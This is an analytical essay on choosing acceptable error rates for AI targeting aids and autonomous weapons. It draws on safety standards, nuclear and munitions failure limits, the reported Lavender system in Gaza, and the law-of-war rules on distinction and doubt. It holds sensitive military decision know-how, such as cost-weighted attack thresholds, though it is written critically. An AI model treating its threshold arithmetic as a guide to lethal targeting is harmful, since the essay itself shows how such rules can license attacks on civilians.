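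The enemy also changes the conditions. The Strategist's *Before applying AI to war, we’d better think about its limitations* (2024) warns that an enemy may drop a telltale behaviour after a few weeks of combat. In the Military Times article that Air Force Times carried, the director of a Ukrainian drone company said that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. A limit should therefore give separate rates for the main conditions, and officials should treat a new kind of camouflage as a new condition.

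A simple count of errors ignores their severity. All six crew members of the F-15Es survived Kuwait's error, whereas three crew members died in the two aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003. Counting only aircraft would make Kuwait's error look worse, even though the Patriot errors killed more people. Recording aircraft losses and deaths separately is usually better than combining them into one score, which can conceal a few terrible errors among many harmless ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* similarly separates strikes on purely civilian targets from strikes on places such as power plants, which can serve both civilian and military purposes and may be lawful targets.

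### Moving the threshold

Most detectors give each object a score, and someone chooses the score above which the system will flag or attack it. Raising this threshold reduces false engagements but increases missed targets. With a higher threshold, the drone software in the earlier example might wrongly flag 10 vehicles instead of 99, but miss 20 of the 100 targets instead of one. One flag in nine would then be wrong, instead of one in two. According to the NSA's slides, its software could find couriers at very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them."

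*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the standard method for choosing the threshold to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Let p be the probability that an object is a valid target, C_false the cost of attacking an invalid target, and C_missed the cost of not attacking a valid one.

The expected cost of attacking is (1 − p) × C_false, because an attack is an error only if the target is not valid. The expected cost of holding fire is p × C_missed. Attacking is the better choice when:

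(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_missed), so the rule is to attack only if:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If officials consider a false engagement nine times as bad as a missed one, the weapon should attack only when the probability that the target is valid exceeds 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. At a probability of 0.8, attacking has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the weapon should hold fire. At 0.95, the expected losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so it should attack.

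The weights can reverse in missile defence. If a missile would kill hundreds of sailors and a mistaken launch would probably waste only an interceptor, officials might consider a missed engagement nine times as bad as a mistaken launch. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, so the ship should fire at any object with more than a 10% chance of being a missile, even if it is probably harmless. But if the object could be an airliner, a mistaken launch could kill everyone aboard, and the threshold should be much higher. The US Army's decision to let Patriot engage ballistic missiles automatically but require manual control against aircraft fits this logic.

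A low threshold doesn't remove the base-rate problem. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 allied flights for every enemy missile. If each flight and each missile appeared once on a crew's screen, a missile would have to be about 500 times as likely as an allied aircraft to produce a given radar signature before the probability that the contact was a missile reached even 0.1.

A threshold of 0.9 means that the most doubtful attack the rule allows has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Most attacks should be less likely to be wrong, so the overall error rate should be below 10 percent. If 10 percent of all attacks are wrong, the most doubtful ones are probably much more likely than that to be wrong.

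*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 90 percent of the objects scored at 0.9 really are targets. A score that only ranks objects from more to less suspicious is not enough. The Air Force's missile program reported 90 percent confidence but was right about 25 percent of the time. With the 9 to 1 weighting, its reported confidence would have put it right at the threshold for attacking. At its true accuracy, attacking would have had an expected loss of 6.75, which is 27 times the expected loss of 0.25 from holding fire.

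### What the rule leaves out

Someone has to decide how many escaped militants are as bad as one dead bus driver, because the rule doesn't set those weights. A precise threshold can make that judgment look like a calculation. The weights also change from one target to the next, which officials can partly address by setting a separate threshold for each target, such as a higher one for a vehicle outside a hospital.

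The rule also allows only two options, attacking or giving up, but a crew can often wait, move a drone closer or ask another unit. If a second look adds little delay or risk, it may be better than either option, even when the probability is above the threshold. Because the rule treats each decision separately, it doesn't account for the possibility that a single software flaw will produce the same error across a fleet.

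The rule's most serious omission is the law of war. It treats every harm as something that a large enough benefit could outweigh. If a military applied it to people using the missile-defence weights, it would permit an attack on someone who was 85 percent likely to be a civilian. The law forbids deliberately attacking civilians however great the military benefit, and requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. A military can therefore use the rule to be more cautious than the law requires, but not less.

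### Lavender

The best-known error rate for an AI targeting aid is about 10 percent, for Lavender, software the Israeli military reportedly used to identify members of armed groups in Gaza. The figure comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call that drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) gives the same figure but relies on the same six interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

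According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and concluded that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of its lists, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

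If the 10 percent rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were marked by mistake. If the sample contained 300 people, for example, the plausible range would be roughly 2,400 to 5,000. These are numbers of people wrongly marked, not killed, since the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing 3,700 mistakes by 2.3 million residents gives 0.16 percent, so Lavender would appear to be more than 99.8 percent accurate about people who were not militants. But for someone on the list, the chance of being there by mistake was one in ten.

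Two things suggest that the true rate was higher than 10 percent. First, one officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." This added people with lower ratings, a larger share of whom were probably civilians, and a sample taken at a higher threshold would not include them. Second, the definition of a militant varied. At times it was broad enough for Lavender to mark police officers and civil defence workers, and a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used a similarly loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants.

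Lavender could also be right about a phone's owner but wrong about who was carrying it. One officer said most of its mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Checking affiliation would not necessarily catch these mistakes.

The size of the list also suggests that it may have included many people who worked for Hamas without fighting for it. If 90 percent of the list was correct, it contained about 33,300 real militants. The Guardian cites American and Israeli estimates that Hamas's military wing had about 25,000 to 30,000 members before the war. Islamic Jihad's fighters could explain some of the difference, and the estimates may have been too low.

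The 10 percent figure also excludes bystanders. Officers said that the army usually attacked these men at home and, early in the war, allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. One officer gave the example of a house containing one militant and 10 civilians. If 100 strikes on such houses killed everyone inside and 10 percent were aimed at the wrong man, the dead would include 90 militants and 1,010 other people. The error rate per attack would be 10 percent, but about 92 percent of the dead would not be militants. Whether the bystanders' deaths were lawful is a separate question from whether Lavender had identified the right man.

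The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and officers to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike. The IDF later told the Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced collateral damage.

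Some evidence contradicts the description of Lavender as merely a database. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and chose the threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the system was either Lavender or a tool using the same technology. Three people familiar with the systems separately told the Post that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

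The dispute over human checking is harder to resolve. One of +972 Magazine's sources described spending 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the target was a man. The Post reported that vetting recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. Its sources said that the military cut the number of pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one, and that some soldiers attacked without any. Practice may have varied between units and from week to week, and a directive that requires independent checks doesn't show that officers carried them out. The only public evidence for the 10 percent figure is the officers' testimony.

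If their account is accurate, the army's choice is hard to justify even by the cost-weighted rule, which is more permissive than the law. An average error rate of 10 percent means the most doubtful people on the list had at least a 10 percent chance of being the wrong target. Under the rule, attacking them made sense only if killing the wrong person was at most nine times as bad as sparing a junior militant. Yet the officers said the army considered these militants too unimportant to justify expensive guided bombs. Attacking a less important target should require more certainty, but the army reportedly lowered its threshold when targets ran short.

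## Choosing a limit from severity and precedent

To use the cost-weighted rule, someone must decide how much worse one error is than another. Safety engineers have long made similar decisions about accidents. They rank possible accidents by severity and likelihood, then decide how much risk to accept. Some militaries and treaties have set a maximum failure rate for a particular kind of weapon. An official could borrow from either approach, though neither was developed for machines that choose targets.

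### The American safety standard

The US military's usual method comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The department amended it in September 2023, and a supplement to the Air Force's safety rules (2026) still relied on the amended version in May 2026. A new edition may follow. In *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard.

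A project team first lists hazards and gives each a severity category. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone, cause irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work, and negligible below that. The team then estimates the accident's probability and reads the risk level from a matrix.

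| Probability | Example bounds | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 0.0001% to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 0.0001% | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

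Suppose a drone might mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle and attack it, and trials suggest that this happens in one attack in 500. The mistake could kill, so its severity is catastrophic. Its probability, 0.2 percent, counts as "occasional", so the risk is High. If a better sensor cuts the rate to one in 5,000, the risk falls to Serious. The risk becomes Medium only if the rate falls below one in a million, and a hazard that could kill someone never rates Low unless the designers eliminate it.

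The bounds come from an optional appendix. The mandatory text mostly describes the levels in words, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item", and lets a team choose its own numbers if it records them. The appendix also doesn't fix the denominator, and suggests missile firings, flight hours or the life of one item. If the original drone makes one attack every 10 flight hours, its rate is one error in 5,000 flight hours, and the risk drops to Serious even though the drone has not improved. If the denominator is instead the drone's life, and it makes 50 attacks in that time, it has a 9.5 percent chance of hitting a bus at least once, and the risk is High again.

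The numbers have a fairly casual origin. McAllister and Turner's history of the standard, *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, credits them to a committee. The levels jump from one in a thousand to one in a million because there were too few of them for each to be a tenth of the one before. One in a million came from munitions work, where it seemed impossible to approach.

For targeting, the matrix is too coarse to distinguish between lethal errors. An error that kills one driver and an error that destroys a full airliner are both rated catastrophic. A drone that wrongly kills someone in one attack in 1,100 also gets the same rating as one that does so in one attack in 900,000. Over 10,000 attacks, the first would make about nine such errors and the second would probably make none. The standard allows tailored matrices with formal approval, so a project team could add categories for larger numbers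 of deaths and split the "remote" probability level.

The standard's ranking of remedies is more useful. Designers should eliminate a hazard if they can. Otherwise they should reduce the risk by, in order of preference, changing the design, adding a safety device, adding a warning, or relying on procedures and training. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could kill. Telling operators to check each target carefully would therefore be a poor answer to a high rate of false engagements.

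### Software without a failure probability

The Department of Defense treats software differently because it considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and says it cannot be based on historical data. Engineers can learn how fast a bolt weakens with use by observing many identical bolts, but a programming mistake is present from the start and causes harm only when particular inputs arrive. The standard therefore bases the amount of checking on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has.

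| Control category | What the software does | Checks required if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no chance for a person or safeguard to intervene safely | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays a danger on which an operator must act at once | The same |
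| Redundant fault tolerant | Needs a person or another system to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | The same, without analysing the code |
| Influential | Informs an operator who does not need to act to prevent an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | None |

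These categories differ from those in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which defines "semi-autonomous" by who selects the target. Here the term depends on whether anything can stop an accident in time. A gun like Phalanx could fall into either of the top two categories, depending on whether its crew can really intervene before it fires at the wrong aircraft.

For decision-support software, the category depends on how well people check its output. Software that recommends targets could count as redundant if several independent safeguards stand between a recommendation and a strike. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man, as one of +972 Magazine's sources described, is hardly an independent safeguard. But a project can skip the code analysis by assuming that the officer will check carefully.

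Completing the checks doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. Two teams could complete all the required work on their targeting software, yet one program might misidentify 1 percent of vehicles and the other 20 percent. The results feed back into the risk assessment, where someone must still judge the probability. The checks also suit conventional programs better than neural networks, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from training data, so an engineer can read every line of a network's code without learning whether it confuses ambulances with troop carriers.

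A team that skips the most demanding checks can still pass, but it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the skipped checks or ask a senior official to accept the risk.

### Whether a wrongly identified civilian is a mishap

All of this applies only to mishaps, which the standard defines as an event or series of events that results in "unintentional death, injury, occupational illness" or various kinds of damage. A missile exploding in its storage rack is plainly a mishap. A drone attacking a bus outside the area its commander chose probably is too, since nobody meant to attack the bus.

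The harder case is an officer who approves a strike on a man whom software has wrongly identified as a militant. The officer intended to kill that man, and the weapon worked, but the officer did not intend to kill a civilian. The standard's wording slightly favours the narrower reading, under which this death is not a mishap, because it expressly includes environmental damage from planned events but not deaths from them. The Pentagon-wide definition, which the Air Force reproduces in a glossary, covers injuries that the department's activities cause to outsiders, but only in "an unplanned event".

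The 2023 amendment addressed civilian harm without settling this. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the amendment defines civilian harm to include civilian deaths and injuries from military operations, and it requires project teams to identify any requirements for reducing such harm. Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap. The amendment grew out of a Pentagon plan that called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or adjust the size of its explosion. These features limit the damage from a misidentification but don't make one less likely.

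*Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a set of slides about the amendment, also lists ways for engineers to support positive identification, including better sensors and AI targeting tools. So the department treats misidentification as partly an engineering problem. A project team can remove the doubt by entering "software identifies a civilian as a target" in its hazard log. Otherwise, the leading cause of false engagements may never be assessed on the matrix.

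### Britain's principle and civil standards

British safety law puts more weight on continuing to reduce risk. Under the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, an organization must keep adding safeguards until the cost, time and trouble of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A 2001 guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggests that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 is generally intolerable for workers, and above one in 10,000 for the public. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk between those limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

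The Ministry of Defence applies the principle to its equipment. If a British drone met its error limit but a £50,000 camera would halve its false engagements, the ministry would need a good reason not to buy the camera. The American standard also calls for reducing risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, but a team can stop before the cost of reducing risk further becomes grossly disproportionate.

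The British figures don't transfer easily to targeting because they concern workers and people living near a hazard, who often benefit from the activity and can complain to a regulator, while a family living under a bombing campaign can do neither. The principle also depends on honest analysis. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety assessment had missed the danger, and a 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the assessors had largely assumed the aircraft was safe.

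Civilian engineers have been more willing than militaries to set failure rates, though usually for equipment rather than judgment. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, which is safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Its strictest level, for systems in continuous use, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Regulators of large airliners require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one per billion flight hours. For software, both fields still set levels of rigour rather than failure rates, much as the Pentagon does.

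Machine learning fits these methods badly because nobody writes down the rules a trained model follows. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, describes ways to use AI in safety functions, such as surrounding it with simpler software that can override it, but sets no error rates. In guidance published the same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will work and to show how well its performance carries over to new data. The guidance covers AI that assists a person or works with one, but does not yet cover more autonomous systems.

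The IEC is drafting a defence version of IEC 61508. The committee draft, *Systems engineering* (2025), went out for a vote in September 2025, and a standards catalogue lists publication for April 2027. An introduction to the project, *IEC 63187*, argues that existing standards tend to concentrate on failures of individual parts and neglect problems that emerge from the whole system. It adds that the risk from defence systems changes with where militaries deploy them. The Patriot that shot down a British jet in 2003 illustrates both points.

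### Limits on accidental nuclear explosions

The strictest published limits apply to nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, the chance that a weapon detonates early in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. The limit is one in a million for each fire, crash or other accident. If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also not exceed one in a million.

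Early attempts to justify such limits were crude. A 1955 Army study converted earthquakes, floods and tornadoes into equivalent nuclear explosions and proposed tolerating accidental explosions at about the same rate. It would have accepted an annual chance of one in 100,000 that one of the largest hydrogen bombs would go off by accident, and one in 125 for bombs of one to 10 kilotons.

In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman checked the study's reasoning using a later report that reprinted the figures. Natural disasters killed roughly 500 Americans a year. For a one in 100,000 yearly risk of an explosion to cause as many deaths on average, a single explosion would have to kill 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time. Hellman considered this ridiculous and suspected sloppy work. The study accepted a 5 percent yearly risk for the smallest weapons,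 which implies about a 39 percent chance of at least one accidental explosion over a decade.

The 1957 report also doubted the comparison because people tend to treat a flood as a tragedy that nobody could prevent, but would blame the military for a nuclear accident. The same objection applies to targeting errors, since a military couldn't justify 50 wrongful deaths by showing that traffic accidents in the same city killed 50 people. The early calculations also counted random component failures but left out human error, which was a bigger danger.

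The modern limits date from 1968 and are far stricter. Engineers meet them mainly by physically isolating the parts that could set off the weapon. A "stronglink" is a switch that lets power through only after it receives a unique pattern of electrical pulses, which lightning or static would be extremely unlikely to produce. A "weaklink" is a part the weapon needs to work, designed to fail early in a fire and so disable the weapon before the stronglink can give way. A weapon typically has two different stronglinks. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given accident, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be one in a million.

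The Department of Defense reports that every American warhead meets the criteria. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) found that no nuclear warhead had detonated by accident, despite many accidents and close calls. That record is reassuring but much too short to confirm a figure like one in a billion, so the department's claim rests largely on component tests and analysis. Older warheads lacked some newer protections. In 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took SRAM-A nuclear missiles off bombers on alert over concern about how their warheads would behave in a fire. The government restricted a weapon it already had because it no longer trusted the safety case, without waiting for an explosion.

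### Mines, cluster munitions and missile ranges

In 1996, the amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works after 120 days. If 10 percent fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail in at most 1 percent of those. The protocol doesn't explain why one in 1,000 is acceptable, but existing designs could meet that limit.

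States that couldn't comply immediately could postpone these requirements for up to nine years. The United States maintained that its own mines easily met the standard in tests. But a 2002 report by Congress's auditors noted that contractors clearing part of Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War had found many more failed American self-destructing mines than the Pentagon's tests would predict. The failure rate seems to have risen outside the test range, even though mines are simple devices compared with targeting software.

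The American limit on failure rates for cluster munitions fared worse. These weapons scatter small bombs, called bomblets, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In 2001, Defense Secretary William Cohen set a goal that future bomblets should work at least 99 percent of the time. A 2008 policy would have banned the use after 2018 of any cluster munition that left more than 1 percent of its bomblets unexploded. The aim was to reduce harm to civilians while keeping a weapon that commanders valued against large formations. But even a 1 percent failure rate can leave many bomblets on the ground. A full salvo of 12 older American rockets releases 7,728, of which about 77 would fail to explode at that rate.

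Almost none of the American stockpile met the limit. The Pentagon believed that one air-dropped model met it, but Human Rights Watch later documented failures of that model in Yemen. In November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the deadline, which was about a year away. Commanders could keep approving the old weapons until enough replacements arrived, with no fixed date. The Pentagon argued that giving them up too soon would leave a dangerous gap in a major war, and Korea was an obvious worry. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells with a failure rate that it put at up to 2.35 percent.

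The decision may have been right, because Ukraine badly needed ammunition, but the policy is a discouraging precedent. The Pentagon had 10 years to meet a simple numerical limit, didn't develop enough compliant weapons, and then removed the deadline. A military could similarly stop enforcing an error limit for AI targeting if it has no acceptable replacement for a system that fails.

Missile and rocket ranges have kept to their limits better. American ranges and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) use similar figures. A launch may cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the public, or one per 10,000 launches on average, and no member of the public may face a risk above one in a million. Range officials have traditionally justified their limits by comparing them with the risk from aircraft overhead, which people already accept. Before launch, analysts estimate where debris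 could fall and how many people are there. If the risk is too high, the range can wait for the wind to change or clear people from the area.

The system that destroys a rocket if it veers off course must have a design reliability of 99.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. A military could set a requirement in the same form for the mechanism that stops an autonomous weapon.

These limits also depend on enforcement. In December 2020, SpaceX launched a Starship prototype after the FAA refused to let it exceed the maximum allowed risk to the public. The rocket exploded on landing but hurt nobody. The FAA required an investigation and delayed further tests until it approved changes. As an outside regulator, the FAA could enforce its limit because it controlled the launch licence, whereas the Pentagon writes, applies and waives most of its own limits on weapons.

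### Why these numbers worked better than targeting limits might

Most of these limits concern physical events that engineers can repeat and count. A tester can drop 10,000 bomblets and count the ones that don't explode, with little dispute about which ones failed. Classifying a man with a phone as a militant or a civilian can be much harder.

Engineers can also describe in advance the conditions that a device must survive. The nuclear handbook's examples of normal conditions include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit and a container falling two inches. Nobody can describe the conditions on a city street that precisely. Unlike a hazard such as lightning, an enemy can also learn what the software looks for and change those conditions in response.

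The handbook gives probabilities for accidental detonation but none for an intruder reaching a weapon. The safeguards it describes against intruders are guards, barriers and exercises. An enemy who disguises a missile launcher as a bread van is also acting deliberately, so the case is closer to an intrusion than to an accident such as a lightning strike.

Backups multiply protection only if they fail independently. A mine's timer and its battery can fail almost independently. Two image-recognition programs trained on similar photographs may make the same mistake about a van, and an officer who sees the photograph with a red box around the van may make it too. If each program is wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but could be as high as one in 100 if they are wrong in the same cases.

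Some parts of an autonomous weapon resemble devices with workable error limits. Testers can measure how often a drone leaves its permitted area, misses its aim point or fails to shut down when its timer runs out, and a military can set a strict limit on each of these failure rates.

### Proposed thresholds for autonomous weapons

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, is the most direct proposal for setting such thresholds. It adapts a framework from climate science in which risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how well people can respond. The same autonomous weapon might therefore be tolerable in open desert and intolerable near a hospital. The paper then places severity and likelihood in a matrix with four risk levels, from negligible to extreme.

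Blanchard and colleagues' example matrix is far more permissive than the Pentagon's. Its lowest likelihood band runs from zero to 20 percent, and serious harm in that band rates as negligible. If the band applied to single attacks, a weapon could cause serious harm in one attack in 10 and still get the best rating. The Pentagon's matrix would rate the same weapon High if the harm could include a death. Blanchard and colleagues offer their matrix only as an illustration, but it shows how much a weapon's rating depends on the boundaries between categories.

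A better idea in the paper is to adjust the rating for the quality of the evidence. A weapon with a low estimated error rate and weak evidence could get the same rating as one with a higher estimated rate and strong evidence. A contractor that had tested a drone on 50 vehicles in good weather would then gain little from reporting no errors and would have a reason to test more.

To decide how much risk to tolerate, they suggest a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

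weight = (I × W₁) / (C × W₂)

I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, and C is how important the competing military interest is in that case. W₁ and W₂ are the general importance of the principle and the interest. A result above 1 favours protecting the principle. For example, if I is 4, C is 2 and W₁ equals W₂, the result is 2, and the weapon should face tighter limits.

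Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers on legal principles, because states have not agreed on them and any choice could look arbitrary. They would leave tolerance levels to a forum that includes militaries, civilians and humanitarian organizations. This would be fairer than letting a weapon's buyer decide alone, but the forum would face the same lack of agreement, and its choices could also look arbitrary. Judging by the UN talks on autonomous weapons, reaching a decision could take many years. Like the cost-weighted rule, the formula could also seem to permit trading away a legal duty.

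### From a campaign to one attack

An official can make the choice of limit less abstract by starting with the harm that would be unacceptable over a whole campaign. Suppose a military expects to make 1,000 drone attacks and is considering a limit of 0.1 percent for false engagements per attack. At that rate, it would expect one false engagement over the campaign (1,000 × 0.001).

A drone with a 0.1 percent false engagement rate would average one false engagement per 1,000 attacks, but a campaign of that size could have none or several. If the attacks are independent, the chance of no false engagements is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one is therefore about 63 percent, so an official who approves the drone because 0.1 percent seems small will probably have to explain a wrongful attack.

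If the official instead wants a 95 percent chance of no false engagements, the calculation runs backwards. With p as the error rate per attack:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.95

p = 1 − 0.95^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.00005

The limit is then about 0.005 percent, or one false engagement in roughly 20,000 attacks. This is about 20 times stricter than 0.1 percent, and the right figure depends on the size of the campaign.

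| Attacks in the campaign | Expected false engagements at 0.1% | Chance of at least one at 0.1% | Rate needed for a 95% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% | 0.0005% |

The 0.005 percent has to cover every source of error. The official might allow 0.002 percent for outdated target information, 0.002 percent for misidentification and 0.001 percent for weapons that miss and hit something else. If the target information is wrong in 0.1 percent of attacks, the drone will exceed its limit even with perfect image recognition.

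The limit can also vary with the severity of the error. A military might demand a 95 percent chance of never hitting a hospital or a school in the whole campaign, while accepting several attacks on empty civilian trucks. This would reserve the strictest and most expensive requirement for the most serious errors.

The weakest assumption is that false engagements are independent of each other. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a software update contains a flaw that causes 10 false engagements, and otherwise the drone makes none. The expected number is still one, but the chance of at least one is now only 10 percent, and the outcome is much worse when they do occur. A campaign limit should therefore come with a stopping rule, such as grounding every drone of that type after the first unexplained false engagement.

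Some commanders would object that a campaign limit becomes stricter as a war grows, which is when they most need the weapon. If the limit grounds the drone and crews instead use artillery that hits the wrong building more often, more civilians could die. The official should therefore compare the drone with whatever the military would otherwise use. But if the official sets only a limit per attack, the total number of mistaken deaths could rise without anyone having decided to accept the increase.

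## Checking the limit against the law of war and human performance

A limit of one false engagement in 1,000 attacks could satisfy a safety board and still allow illegal attacks. The law of war applies to the people who plan and carry out each attack, and none of its targeting rules sets an acceptable error rate. Most of these rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the treaty but accepts most of its targeting rules as customary law, which binds every country.

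### The legal tests

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks qualify by their nature, but a house usually qualifies only while the enemy uses or plans to use it for military purposes.

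If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are. A similar presumption protects homes, schools and places of worship. Taken literally, these rules would prohibit almost every attack, because some doubt nearly always remains. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that states have never applied them so strictly. The Pentagon's law of war manual long denied that the presumption was customary law, but a 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

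Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, which include verifying the target and choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. This duty applies even when they use very accurate systems. If a drone misidentifies one vehicle in 10,000, and a five-second check against a list of ambulances would catch half of those mistakes, the commander should run the check. Lawyers dispute whether the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, complied with this duty.

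The rule of proportionality prohibits attacking even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A drone that never misidentified anyone could still break the rule by destroying an apartment block to kill one sniper, and a limit on false engagements wouldn't prevent that.

Error rates matter most in the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is unlawful everywhere. Many weapons will be lawful only in some settings. For example, a drone may be accurate enough for a front line but not for a suburb, and reviewers can restrict its use accordingly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines who must review weapons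 that use AI and what they must review. Timing is also a problem, because a software update can change a drone's error rate overnight without anyone buying a new weapon.

### Reasonable certainty

The diplomats who negotiated the protocol between 1974 and 1977 rejected more specific wording on doubt. Belgium and Britain, for example, proposed presuming a person to be a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applied only in cases of "substantial doubt" and did not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

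Lawyers therefore ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. One expert manual on air warfare defines the relevant doubt as the amount that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. This definition is nearly circular, but a single percentage would work badly. A soldier under fire may have two seconds and a glimpse through smoke, while a general planning a strike may have three weeks of video. A percentage the soldier could meet would be far too lenient for the general. Most commanders also have no trustworthy probability to compare with it.

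The American and Israeli militaries both describe their standard as "reasonable certainty." The phrase alone doesn't settle whether an attacker could rely on Lavender, the Israeli software that was reportedly wrong about one person in ten. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that the standard rises when commanders have good intelligence, plenty of time and several chances to strike without danger to their own forces. So if a drone can safely circle for another 20 minutes, its commander may need more certainty than the platoon it replaced would have needed.

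Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, tried to make the standard more exact by borrowing from the law on police searches, in which a greater intrusion requires stronger evidence. As Schmitt and Schauss describe his proposal, reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack apparent enemy soldiers and equipment. Attacking an object normally used by civilians would require probable cause, and attacking a civilian who seemed to be taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence. Attacking irregular fighters far from an active battlefield would require something like clear and convincing evidence. American lawyers usually read preponderance as just over 50 percent and often put clear and convincing evidence at around 75 percent. Even Corn's strictest standard might therefore allow an attack with a one in four chance of being wrong.

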